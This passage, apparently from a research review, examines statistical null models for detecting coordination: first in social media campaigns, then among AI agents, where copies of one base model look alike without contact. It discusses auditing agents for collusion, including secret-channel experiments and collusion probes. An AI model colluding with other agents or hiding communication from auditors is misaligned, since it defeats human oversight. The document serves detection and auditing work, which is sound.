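A pair of accounts can now have three p-values, none of them remarkable. Silva and colleagues tried both keeping the smallest and multiplying all three. Multiplying combines weak evidence, so that three p-values of 0.1 become 0.001. But the product isn't a p-value. Even if the three tests were independent, innocent pairs would get a product of 0.001 or less about 3 percent of the time. And the tests aren't independent, because two people who follow the same news story may well share both its hashtag and its links.

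The next step combines the pair scores into a score for each account. The best-performing version multiplied an account's values across all its partners, the accounts with which it shared at least one item. The score therefore depends partly on how many partners an account has. An account with 100 partners, each at an unremarkable 0.5, gets a product of about 10⁻³⁰, while an account with a single partner at the lowest possible value for one indicator gets 10⁻⁵. Silva and colleagues say their combined scores are not calibrated p-values and use them only to rank accounts.

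They tested the rankings on nine of the campaigns for which Seckin and colleagues had collected control accounts. The table gives the AUROC for two versions, one using only an account's most suspicious partner and one using all its partners. Both multiply the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUROC, strongest partner | AUROC, all partners |
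|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The version that uses all partners has a mean AUROC of about 0.75, but its results vary widely between campaigns. In the Venezuelan data, it ranks nearly every campaign account above nearly every ordinary one. In Iran 6, it does worse than chance, usually ranking ordinary users as more suspicious than campaign accounts. The side effect of counting partners may be part of the reason. On Iran 6, the two versions that use only the strongest partner stay slightly above chance, while all six that use more of the network fall well below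 it. Silva and colleagues don't test this explanation. No single version was best on every campaign.

The scores also cover only a minority of accounts. The activity filters kept about half of the campaign accounts in the nine datasets but only 3.5 percent of the controls (about 5,000 of 142,000), partly because the dataset holds so few posts from each control account. The AUROC therefore measures how well the method separates active campaign accounts from unusually active ordinary users. It excludes the many campaign accounts that post too little to get a score, including 575 of the 699 accounts in the Chinese campaign.

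Silva and colleagues also leave comparing their method with others to future work, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from the null model. Luceri and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.84 without a null model. They joined two accounts if any of five kinds of behaviour linked them, and scored each account by how central it was in the combined network. But they used a different selection of campaigns and tuned their cut-offs on the labels, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

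### Shared interests

According to the paper that proposes it, the shuffling null doesn't account for topics, communities or timing. Leaving out topics is the most serious of these omissions, because it can make innocent people look coordinated even when the null exactly matches each person's activity and each item's popularity.

Suppose the 10,000 posts fall into ten topics of 1,000 posts each, all posts are equally popular, and every account shares 100 posts from a single favourite topic. Two chess fans who have never met will have about ten posts in common (100 × 100 / 1,000), and about four times in five they will have eight or more. Shuffling mixes chess posts with everybody else's, so under the null the expected overlap is one post, and the probability of eight or more is still about 1 in 150,000. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that these accounts choose posts at random from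 the whole pool, but an investigator who takes this as proof of coordination is mistaken.

Two AI agents running on the same base model are in a similar position, since they share preferences that shuffling would erase.

An investigator could shuffle only within topics, much as Tumminello and colleagues tested gene families in groups of equal popularity. The chess fans would then no longer look coordinated. But somebody has to decide what counts as a topic, and if a campaign created the topic, shuffling within it would hide the campaign. Another solution is to use real accounts as controls. Those that Pantè and colleagues used already shared many of the campaigns' interests, so nobody had to model those interests.

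The null model can also be biased toward missing campaigns, because Silva and colleagues estimate each item's popularity from all the accounts, including those in the campaign. If a large campaign uses a hashtag heavily, the hashtag counts as popular, so it seems less surprising when two accounts share it. In the UAE data, campaign accounts made up 86 percent of the accounts scored. Silva and colleagues also delete everything after the question mark in a web address. YouTube puts the code that identifies a video there, so links to different videos can look identical.

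### Shuffling times instead of items

The shuffling null also ignores timing, so it treats two accounts that post the same link within a second of each other the same as two that post it a year apart. The opposite approach is to keep the items and shuffle the times. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) did this for news channels covering Venezuela by randomly reassigning the timestamps within each Telegram channel. This kept each channel's messages but destroyed any real synchrony between channels. The detector found no coordinated pairs in either the shuffled or the real data, so the test gives some reassurance about false alarms but can't show that the detector would detect a campaign.

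*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) builds timing into the similarity score. It starts from a formula for scientific co-authorship, in which a paper with *n* authors adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the link between any two of them. On social media, a URL shared by only two accounts adds 1 to the link between them, while a URL shared by 101 accounts adds 0.01 to the link between any two. Each contribution then decays exponentially with the time between the two posts. The method also keeps separate networks for different kinds of behaviour, so that accounts can't hide a campaign's shared hashtags under a mass of random likes. It outperformed earlier methods on labelled datasets.

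But uncoordinated accounts can also post at about the same time because they are reacting to the same event, such as the State of the Union address, which caused some of Vargas and colleagues' false alarms. A score that gives more weight to closeness in time would make such bursts of posts look even more suspicious, unless the null model includes the event that triggered them.

### Matched twins

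A different kind of null avoids most of these problems by comparing each suspect with a counterpart that did the same things in the same places at the same times. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, September 2026) built such counterparts from real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

For each product, they used the first 120 ratings to establish its normal rating pattern. They then took a later block of 30 reviews, changed six of the lower ratings to five stars, and credited the false ratings to invented accounts that each reviewed eight products. Every invented attacker had a clean twin that reviewed the same products at the same times but kept the original ratings. Each attacker and its twin were equally active, so activity alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and shared interests and news events couldn't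 separate them either.

An account's score adds up how far ratings moved from normal in the blocks it reviewed. Guo and colleagues measure this distance as the average number of stars by which ratings would have to shift to turn the product's usual distribution into the block's. Even honest ratings never match a product's history perfectly, so the raw distance is always positive, and busy accounts would build up high scores just by reviewing many blocks. To correct for this, their main detector subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce. In the twin experiment, they subtract the clean block's distance from the attacked block's, which removes the problem directly.

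The score separated attackers from twins with an AUROC of 0.744. The attack moved ratings away from normal in only 64 percent of the blocks, but summing eight blocks per account made the pattern clearer. When Guo and colleagues instead changed ratings in pairs that kept the average the same, such as by turning a three and a four into a two and a five, the AUROC rose to 0.909.

The method can miss collusion because it detects unusual ratings, not contact between accounts. In a test on a narrower set of products, a weaker attack with three false ratings per block brought the ratings closer to each product's history. The AUROC fell to 0.182, so the method usually rated the attackers as less suspicious than their twins.

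Guo and colleagues could make exact twins only because they staged the attack themselves. An investigator on a real platform can't see what the ratings would have been without the suspect. Guo and colleagues also hid their invented attackers among about 1.68 million real reviewers and ranked all the accounts without using the twins. An investigator following that ranking would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the attackers. Ranking accounts by number of reviews would have put half of them in the first 907, because few real reviewers in the data had written as many as eight.

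## Why do copies of one model look coordinated when they are not?

Copies of one base model share preferences that the shuffling null does not account for, so they can keep picking the same items without any contact. The size of the test's error depends on how similar the models are. Researchers have measured this similarity in several ways, but some of those measurements also need a better baseline.

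### How alike are models that have no contact?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It leaves out right answers because two good models will agree on many of them simply by being right. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, pairs of models chose the same wrong option an average of 42 percent of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 13 percent. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random choice.

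Random choice is a lenient baseline. Exam writers pick wrong options that tempt people, so human candidates with no contact would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Differences between pairs of models are better evidence, because all pairs on a leaderboard answered the same questions. With other features held fixed, two Hugging Face models agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One HELM pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

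In a simulated job market, up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have got none (0.75 to the power of 20). An applicant rejected by all 20 firms might well suspect a blacklist, though some were presumably just weak applicants whom 20 human recruiters would also have rejected.

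Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error is its forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions suspected of this, and the mean correlation barely changed (0.78 instead of 0.77). Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

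That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which alone makes them correlated. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1, and half the outcomes are yes. The variance of each forecast is 1/12 and the variance of the outcome is 1/4, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, which is within Spiro's range. The three models forecast much better than random guessers, so their similarity may still be real. But to learn how much of it is unusual, somebody would have to score individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions in the same way.

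A model's answers can be similar even when requests are open-ended and leave more room for variety than multiple-choice questions or forecasts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers per model to each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

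Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a length and a tone. They therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. In the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues concede that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

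Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have used that image since Heraclitus, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit. A small attempt to collect human answers online failed because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

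An auditor looking for collusion can compare how often two copies of one model match with how often two other agents in the same population match. This is more useful to the auditor than knowing whether models are less varied than people, which matters a great deal for debates about creativity.

### Where the likeness comes from

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* comes closest to explaining why copies of one model look coordinated when they are not. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models separately on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and marked each answer right or wrong. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. Other experiments varied the temperature, the agents' roles and the training.

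| Comparison by Begin and colleagues | Error correlation, more alike | Error correlation, less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, or different models | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Temperature of 0.3, or of 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Uniform agents, or ten different roles | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| After preference training, or before it (Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters) | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The role comparison used a simulated prediction market where agents saw the current price, so imitation may have raised both figures.

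Copies of a model have the same weights, so given the same text they assign the same probability to every possible next word. Their outputs differ only because each copy draws its words at random from those probabilities. If one answer has nearly all the probability, the copies will nearly always agree. By a standard formula, *N* forecasters with correlation ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that when companies use several agents to check one another's work, a shared error can look exactly like successful corroboration.

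Preference training adjusts a model toward answers that raters or a scoring model prefer, which concentrates probability on a few of them. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this training, so the rise in correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 is good evidence that the training makes answers more alike. In a version with 70 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Different models also learn from overlapping text, which probably accounts for part of the 0.40 correlation between them.

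Some of the correlation must also come from the shared input, because agents of any kind tend to fail together on hard questions. Xu and colleagues use a similar point to explain why different models' forecasts were correlated in Spiro's study, while different models' bids in their own auction had almost no correlation after they accounted for the visible facts. They reason that competent models all approach the right answer when forecasting, but can bid in many reasonable ways.

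Low temperature makes copies' answers more alike because it shifts probability toward the answer a model already favours. In the strictest analysis by Xu and colleagues, the average correlation between copies' unexplained bids fell from 0.070 at a temperature of 0 to −0.004 at 1.4. The individual estimates are noisy, but the downward trend is statistically significant. Raising the temperature does not fully solve the problem, however. Begin and colleagues reduced the error correlation to 0.21 at a temperature of 1.5, but accuracy fell from about 71 to 62 percent. Raising the temperature also has little effect when the alternatives start with almost no probability. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that one model's sentence ratings stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2. Repeated runs varied randomly around one fixed judgment,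 whereas different people had different judgments.

Prompts and tools can make copies behave alike for reasons unrelated to their weights. Two operators may copy the same prompt from a tutorial, or use shopping tools that list products in the same order, which matters because models often favour the first option. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and the models tended to take whichever came first. Different prompts can also make copies behave differently, as the ten roles did for Begin and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or telling a model to avoid what most models would write, cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

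### Focal points need a baseline

People who can't communicate can sometimes coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. The blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* tested whether models can do this by giving five reasoning models 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe", and telling each to give the same answer as the others. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt.

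The experiment had no condition in which the models answered the same prompts without being told to match, so it does not establish that they can coordinate without contact. Most models may say "Paris" when asked for a European capital, in which case the instruction to match had no effect.

Aharon and colleagues gave models and people the same multiple-choice questions with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or choose the same option as a partner. Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen participants pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random picking scores 1.

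| Questions and participants | Told only to pick | Told to match | Share of the excess over 1 already present when picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.85 | 14% |
| Amsterdam, Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 82% |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 2.18 | 17% |
| Nottingham, Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 | 81% |

Most of the matching among people appeared only when they had a reason to match, but the Llama models matched nearly as much without a reason as with one. On a question about which prize to win, the models matched slightly more when they were not asked to match (2.80) than when they were (2.71).

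*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models with a group of people on open questions, such as naming a city. Depending on the condition, participants were rewarded for any valid answer, for giving the same answer as a partner, or for giving a different one. When any valid answer earned the reward, every model matched its own copies substantially more often than people matched one another. With a reward for matching, copies agreed 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. With a reward for differing, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time and people 4 percent.

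The models responded to the incentives, and their written reasoning often described the right strategy, so habit does not explain all of the matching. But they could not fully avoid matching, even when it worked against them. Therefore, if rival copies of one model keep choosing the same option against their own interests, that does not show that they have a secret arrangement. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect, which suggests that the matching doesn't depend on the agents having information about each other.

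### Imitation of visible choices

Agents may also become alike by watching one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. At each step, one agent saw all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, according to ScienceAlert's coverage of the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*.

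For nearly all the models tested, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the first option:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. At β = 3.75, an agent that sees a 60–40 split (*m* = 0.2) joins the majority with probability 0.82, so small majorities quickly grow. A group reaches full agreement in a practical amount of time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Since β usually falls as groups grow, most models have a maximum group size for reaching agreement this way. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above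 the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. These are old models, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits.

Imitation is less reliable when the choice is more complicated. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages to try to agree on a number. They often failed even with no saboteurs in the group, usually because they ran out of time or stopped converging, and larger groups did worse.

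Imitation counts as coordination, but it can leave the same record as a shared preference, which doesn't. Suppose 1,000 agents all choose option A. If they imitated one another from a random start, they could just as easily have settled on B, and might in a new run. If their base model favours A, each would have chosen it alone. An auditor with the record of only one run can't tell which happened.

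### Which assumption of the shuffling null fails

The shuffling null keeps each agent's number of choices and each item's popularity. Let *p*(*j*) be item *j*'s share of all the choices in the data. After shuffling, every choice is in effect a random draw from these shares, whoever makes it, so two agents pick the same item with probability

Σ *p*(*j*)²

Two copies of one model draw from the model's own shares instead. If *q*(*j*) is the probability that the model picks item *j*, they match with probability

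Σ *q*(*j*)²

Neither copy influences the other, so their choices are independent once we know which model they run on. Under the null, choices are independent once we know only how active the agents are and how popular the items are, which is a stronger assumption. It fails whenever a group of agents has its own favourites, as with the two chess fans who had never met.

In a hypothetical population of agents, 10 percent are copies of one model. On every task, each agent chooses one item without communicating with the others. Each copy is equally likely to pick any of the same 20 items, and every other agent is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 items that include those 20.

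Two copies match on 1 task in 20, or 5 percent. To find what the pooled null predicts, we need each item's overall popularity. A favourite of the copies gets 0.1 × 1/20 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.0059 of all choices, and any other item gets 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.0009. The predicted probability of a match is therefore

20 × 0.0059² + 980 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 percent. Over 200 tasks, the null predicts 0.3 matches for any pair, while two innocent copies have 10 on average. Under the null, the probability of 10 or more matches is about one in a trillion.

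The null is wrong because it applies the population's average match rate to every pair. About 1 percent of pairs consist of two copies of the same model, and these match 5 percent of the time. The other 99 percent match 0.1 percent of the time. The average is 0.149 percent, which is too low for pairs of copies and too high for all other pairs.

At a significance level of 1 percent, three matches in 200 tasks are enough to flag a pair of agents, but 99.8 percent of pairs of copies that are not colluding have at least three. In a population of 1,000 agents, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to eight matches, and about 79 percent of these pairs still reach it.

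If the null comes from copies alone, the expected number of matches is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1, so a pair with 10 matches is ordinary. A pair with 25 is about five standard deviations above the mean. Even with the distribution's long upper tail, chance would produce 25 or more matches in only about one pair of copies in 38,000. Two copies that had agreed on their choices for 16 of the 200 tasks, and chose separately on the rest, would average about 25 matches. The pooled null flags both that pair and an innocent pair, so it cannot distinguish them.

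The error depends on what share of the agents are copies. If copies made up 90 percent of the population, the pooled null would predict a match rate of 4.1 percent, close to the true 5 percent, and if every agent were a copy, it would predict the true rate exactly. Shuffling is therefore most misleading when a model is common enough to produce many pairs of copies but too rare to dominate the pool.

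Even when all the agents are copies of one model, the test can falsely indicate coordination if the model favours different items on different tasks. Suppose the copies still choose among 20 items on each task, but a different 20 each time, so that over many tasks all 1,000 items are equally popular. Shuffling choices across tasks then gives an expected match rate of 0.1 percent, while the copies still match 5 percent of the time. This is likely to be common in practice, since a language model's choices depend on the text it is given.

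### More data makes the error worse

Collecting more data makes the test more likely to flag innocent copies, because the gap between their true match rate and the predicted rate stays the same while the random variation that could hide it shrinks. In the example, a test at the 1 percent level flags about 26 percent of innocent pairs of copies with 20 tasks and 99.8 percent with 200.

The same thing happens with much weaker likeness. Xu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.053 between copies' bids after accounting for everything visible about the orders. If two series of bids are really independent, the correlation measured over *N* rounds varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. A measured correlation *r* becomes significant at the 5 percent level when *r*√*N* exceeds 1.96, so the number of rounds required is

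*N* ≈ (1.96 / 0.053)² ≈ 1,370

After 1,370 rounds, a pair of copies that are not colluding but have a true correlation of 0.053 has about an even chance of being flagged. After 2,800 rounds, the chance is about 80 percent. For the developer whose models had the highest correlation, 0.17, the chance would reach one half after 130 rounds. Two copies in a weekly furniture auction would need 26 years to complete 1,370 rounds, but agents that bid once a minute would need less than a day.

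Correcting for the number of pairs only delays the problem. With 200 agents, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of rounds needed to reach significance from 1,370 to about 7,900. Agents that bid once a minute complete that many rounds in five and a half days.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in real bids from the Ethereum auction market. They took 55 pairs of bidders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and varied how many of those auctions they analysed. As the number of auctions rose thirtyfold, the 95th percentile of the correlations fell from 0.153 to 0.028 in shuffled data, but only from 0.910 to 0.893 in the real data. These bidders don't run language models, and some of the pairs belong to a single operator, so the high correlations have other causes. But an auditor who took the threshold from shuffled data would flag more and more lawful pairs as the records grew.

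### Clusters that look like rings

Linking the flagged pairs into a network, as investigators of social media campaigns do, makes the copies stand out as a cluster. In the 20-item example with 1,000 agents, 100 of them copies, the corrected test flags about 3,900 of the 4,950 pairs of copies, so each copy is linked to about 78 of the other 99. Pairs that include any other agent average 0.2 matches in 200 tasks and almost never reach eight, so the rest of the network is empty. A colluding ring would also appear as a tightly connected group among independent agents.

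If a population of agents runs on several base models, the agents on each model could form a separate cluster. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents on different models produced very different market shares for the same set of products, so models can favour different products even among ordinary goods. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI shoppers concentrate on a few products and that a model update can substantially shift market shares. An update could therefore make a whole cluster switch products at about the same time, which would look like coordination.

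Copies of one model resemble each other in how they act as well as in what they choose. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier on records of AI agents' clicks, keystrokes and pauses in a web browser. On four benchmarks, it identified the underlying model about ten times as often as random guessing would, and it could also recognise families of models. Timing was the most useful clue until the researchers added delays to the records, after which the classifier relied on the actions themselves. A coordination detector that looks for similar pauses or click sequences will pick up the same patterns and group agents by model.

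The clusters won't always match the model names. Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 came from different companies but shared nearly all their errors, so an auditor who saw agents from two suppliers in one cluster could easily mistake that for coordination. Copies of one model with very different prompts may also fall into separate clusters.

Real collusion is also harder to find in such a network. If two of the 100 copies collude, theirs is one of about 3,900 links, and checking the cluster by hand is unlikely to identify them because every member behaves like the others.

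## What would a control dataset for AI agents have to contain?

An auditor of AI agents can often run isolated copies of the suspected agents as controls, whereas social media researchers had to search for ordinary accounts that resembled a campaign's. The copies are a fair comparison only if they match the suspected agents in everything that affects behaviour except contact between agents.

### Translating the social media recipe

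Seckin and colleagues matched control accounts to campaigns by hashtag and date, and Schoch and colleagues also matched them by how often they posted. All three variables have counterparts for agents, but agents also have five properties affecting their behaviour that ordinary accounts lack.

| Social media controls | Agent controls | Basis for matching on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag | Task and exact input | Tested |
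| Date | Time of the run | Inference |
| Number of posts | Number of actions | Partly tested |
| None | Base model and version | Tested |
| None | System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Tested |
| None | Tools and harness (the program that carries out the model's actions) | Tested |
| None | Memory | Inference |
| None | Temperature | Tested |

An auditor can give control agents exactly the text that the suspects saw, whereas a hashtag only roughly indicates what an account was discussing. The input matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues removed almost all the correlation between different models' bids by accounting for the visible features of each order. Time probably matters too, because agents may look up news or prices and a provider may change the model behind a product name.

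A record with more actions shows more of a model's characteristic behavior. The classifier in *Known By Their Actions*, which identifies the model behind a browsing agent, had an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.27 after 10 actions and 0.72 after 100. Control records should therefore be about as long as the suspects' records. Auditors can record the control runs in full, which avoids the mismatch in record length between the campaign and control accounts that Seckin and colleagues used.

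The same classifier's score depended heavily on the harness and the prompt. After training in one browser harness, it did little better than chance in another, although training on both raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81. On one shopping benchmark, telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut the score from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining on records made with the new prompt raised it to 0.955, so the models still had recognisable habits, but the prompt had changed them. Controls run under a different prompt from the suspect agents' would therefore give an auditor the wrong baseline.

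*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the mix of actions that ten coding agents used, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The same model in two harnesses scored 0.533, about as far apart as different generations of one model family (0.518). The 0.533 may be unusually high because one harness runs a fixed 13-step procedure whatever the task. A model trained on another model's records was much closer to its teacher, at 0.250, so an auditor can't assume that two agents behave independently just because their models have different names.

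Experiments by Begin and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues give direct evidence for matching temperature, since copies became less alike as it rose. The case for matching memory rests only on the reasoning that a model's output depends on all the text it receives, including notes saved from earlier tasks.

No published dataset appears to match on all eight variables and also record whether the agents had contact. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) comes closest for agents in ordinary use. It covers 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. For each post that drew a burst of comments or votes, Mukherjee and colleagues chose control posts from the same community, created at about the same time and matched on early conditions such as the author's activity. This is close to the social media recipe, but the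 records don't include the base model, prompt or tools, so they can't show whether a burst came from copies of one model. The labels are also weak because they rely on the platform's own spam marks, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that nobody has verified that the unmarked agents are innocent. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) is a continuing record of the same network, but it has no matched control group.

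Laboratory datasets contain the technical details that Moltbook's records lack. *Known By Their Actions* includes records of 14 models working separately on the same browsing and shopping tasks. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reran 50 coding tasks three more times under each of five combinations of model and harness, for 750 runs in all. Repeats of a task under the same combination are in effect runs by isolated copies of an agent. But neither dataset was made to study contact between agents. *Colosseum* (2026) does study contact, using paired runs of two agents with and without a secret channel. Most of its models have only ten such pairs, which by its own account is too few to establish collusive actions by any single model.

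### What each control removes

In the 20-item example, two colluding copies of one model chose the same item on 25 of 200 tasks, while isolated copies did so on 10 tasks on average. The table adds other controls an auditor might use. The results for the last three are invented.

| Control pairs | Average matches in 200 tasks | What they share with the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Different models on the same tasks | 0.2 | Tasks |
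| Isolated copies of the suspects' model | 10 | Tasks, model, prompt, tools and settings |
| The suspects before they had a channel | 11 | Everything about these two agents that has not changed |
| Copies that use a channel for permitted work | 14 | The same as isolated copies, plus contact |
| Agents taken from separate runs of the suspects' setup | 12 | The same setup and kind of channel, but a different partner |

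If a control group shares a feature with the suspected agents, that feature cannot explain a difference between the two groups. A control group of different models working on the same tasks therefore accounts only for similarity that comes from the tasks. It is mainly useful for measuring how much the shared model contributes, which here is 9.8 of the 25 matches.

Comparing the suspects with isolated copies controls for both the task and the model, but the copies must have no way to communicate. If two copies can write to the same folder or edit the same web page, contact between them would raise the baseline similarity. The auditor also needs to give the copies the suspects' prompt. If the operators won't disclose it, the auditor can run copies under a range of plausible prompts and use the highest similarity found as the baseline, which protects innocent agents but misses weaker collusion.

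Comparing the suspects with their own earlier records removes the effect of a hidden prompt if the prompt stayed the same. But other things may change when the channel opens. For example, the provider could have updated the model in the same week, which could have made the agents more alike. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the change in isolated copies over the same period. If the suspects rose from 11 matches to 25 while the isolated copies rose from 10 to 13, the correction leaves 14 − 3 = 11 matches to explain.

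Contact can make agents more alike even when they don't collude. Two agents that discuss delivery dates read each other's messages, and a language model's choices depend on what it has read. Copies that use a channel for permitted work show how much similarity ordinary contact produces. In the example, these copies average 14 matches, 4 more than isolated copies, so harmless conversation could account for 4 of the suspects' 15 extra matches. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses agents that are told to collude but refuse, which are an even closer comparison.

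An auditor can also make controls by recombining real pairs. If the suspects' setup has run many times, the auditor can pair the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. These two had the same roles and kind of channel as a real pair but never dealt with each other. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, used this method to test whether software could tell if two conversations came from the same suspected scammer. They began with 471 pairs of conversations from Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, each pair from one suspected scammer. They then shuffled the second conversations within each platform to get 471 pairs from different scammers. Because both groups contain exactly the same conversations, a classifier can't separate them by platform or by how often a conversation appears.

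Comparison with recombined pairs hides collusion that was planned before the runs began, because the plan is present in every run and the recombined agents follow it too. Comparison with isolated copies also hides any collusion that the copies would reproduce on their own.

### Subtracting the copies' similarity

The basic estimate is

excess similarity = observed similarity − average similarity of isolated copies

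For the suspects, this is 12.5 percent − 5 percent = 7.5 percentage points, or 15 matches in 200 tasks. We can also estimate how many choices the agents arranged. Suppose they arranged a share *c* of their choices and matched on the rest at the copies' rate *q*. The observed match rate is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which gives

*c* = (observed rate − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.079

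or about 16 of the 200 tasks.

Both figures are uncertain, because matches are partly luck. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the suspects' 25 matches is √(200 × 0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 4.7. If the auditor ran 100 separate control pairs, whose match counts have a standard deviation of 3.1, the standard error of their average is 3.1/√100 ≈ 0.3. The 95 percent interval for the excess is about 6 to 24 matches. More control runs would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 tasks for the suspects. The suspects have 11 more matches than copies that use a channel for permitted work, with an interval of about 2 to 20.

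To decide whether a pair is unusual, the auditor should use the spread of the individual control pairs, not the standard error of their average. Pairs of copies average 10 matches, and individual pairs vary by about 3, so an innocent pair with 12 matches is ordinary even though it is more than six standard errors above the average.

The estimate will also be too high if the auditor chose the pair for its many matches. Among thousands of pairs, the one with the most matches usually got some of them by chance and will match less often on new tasks. A fair estimate requires a second set of tasks that was not used to choose the pair.

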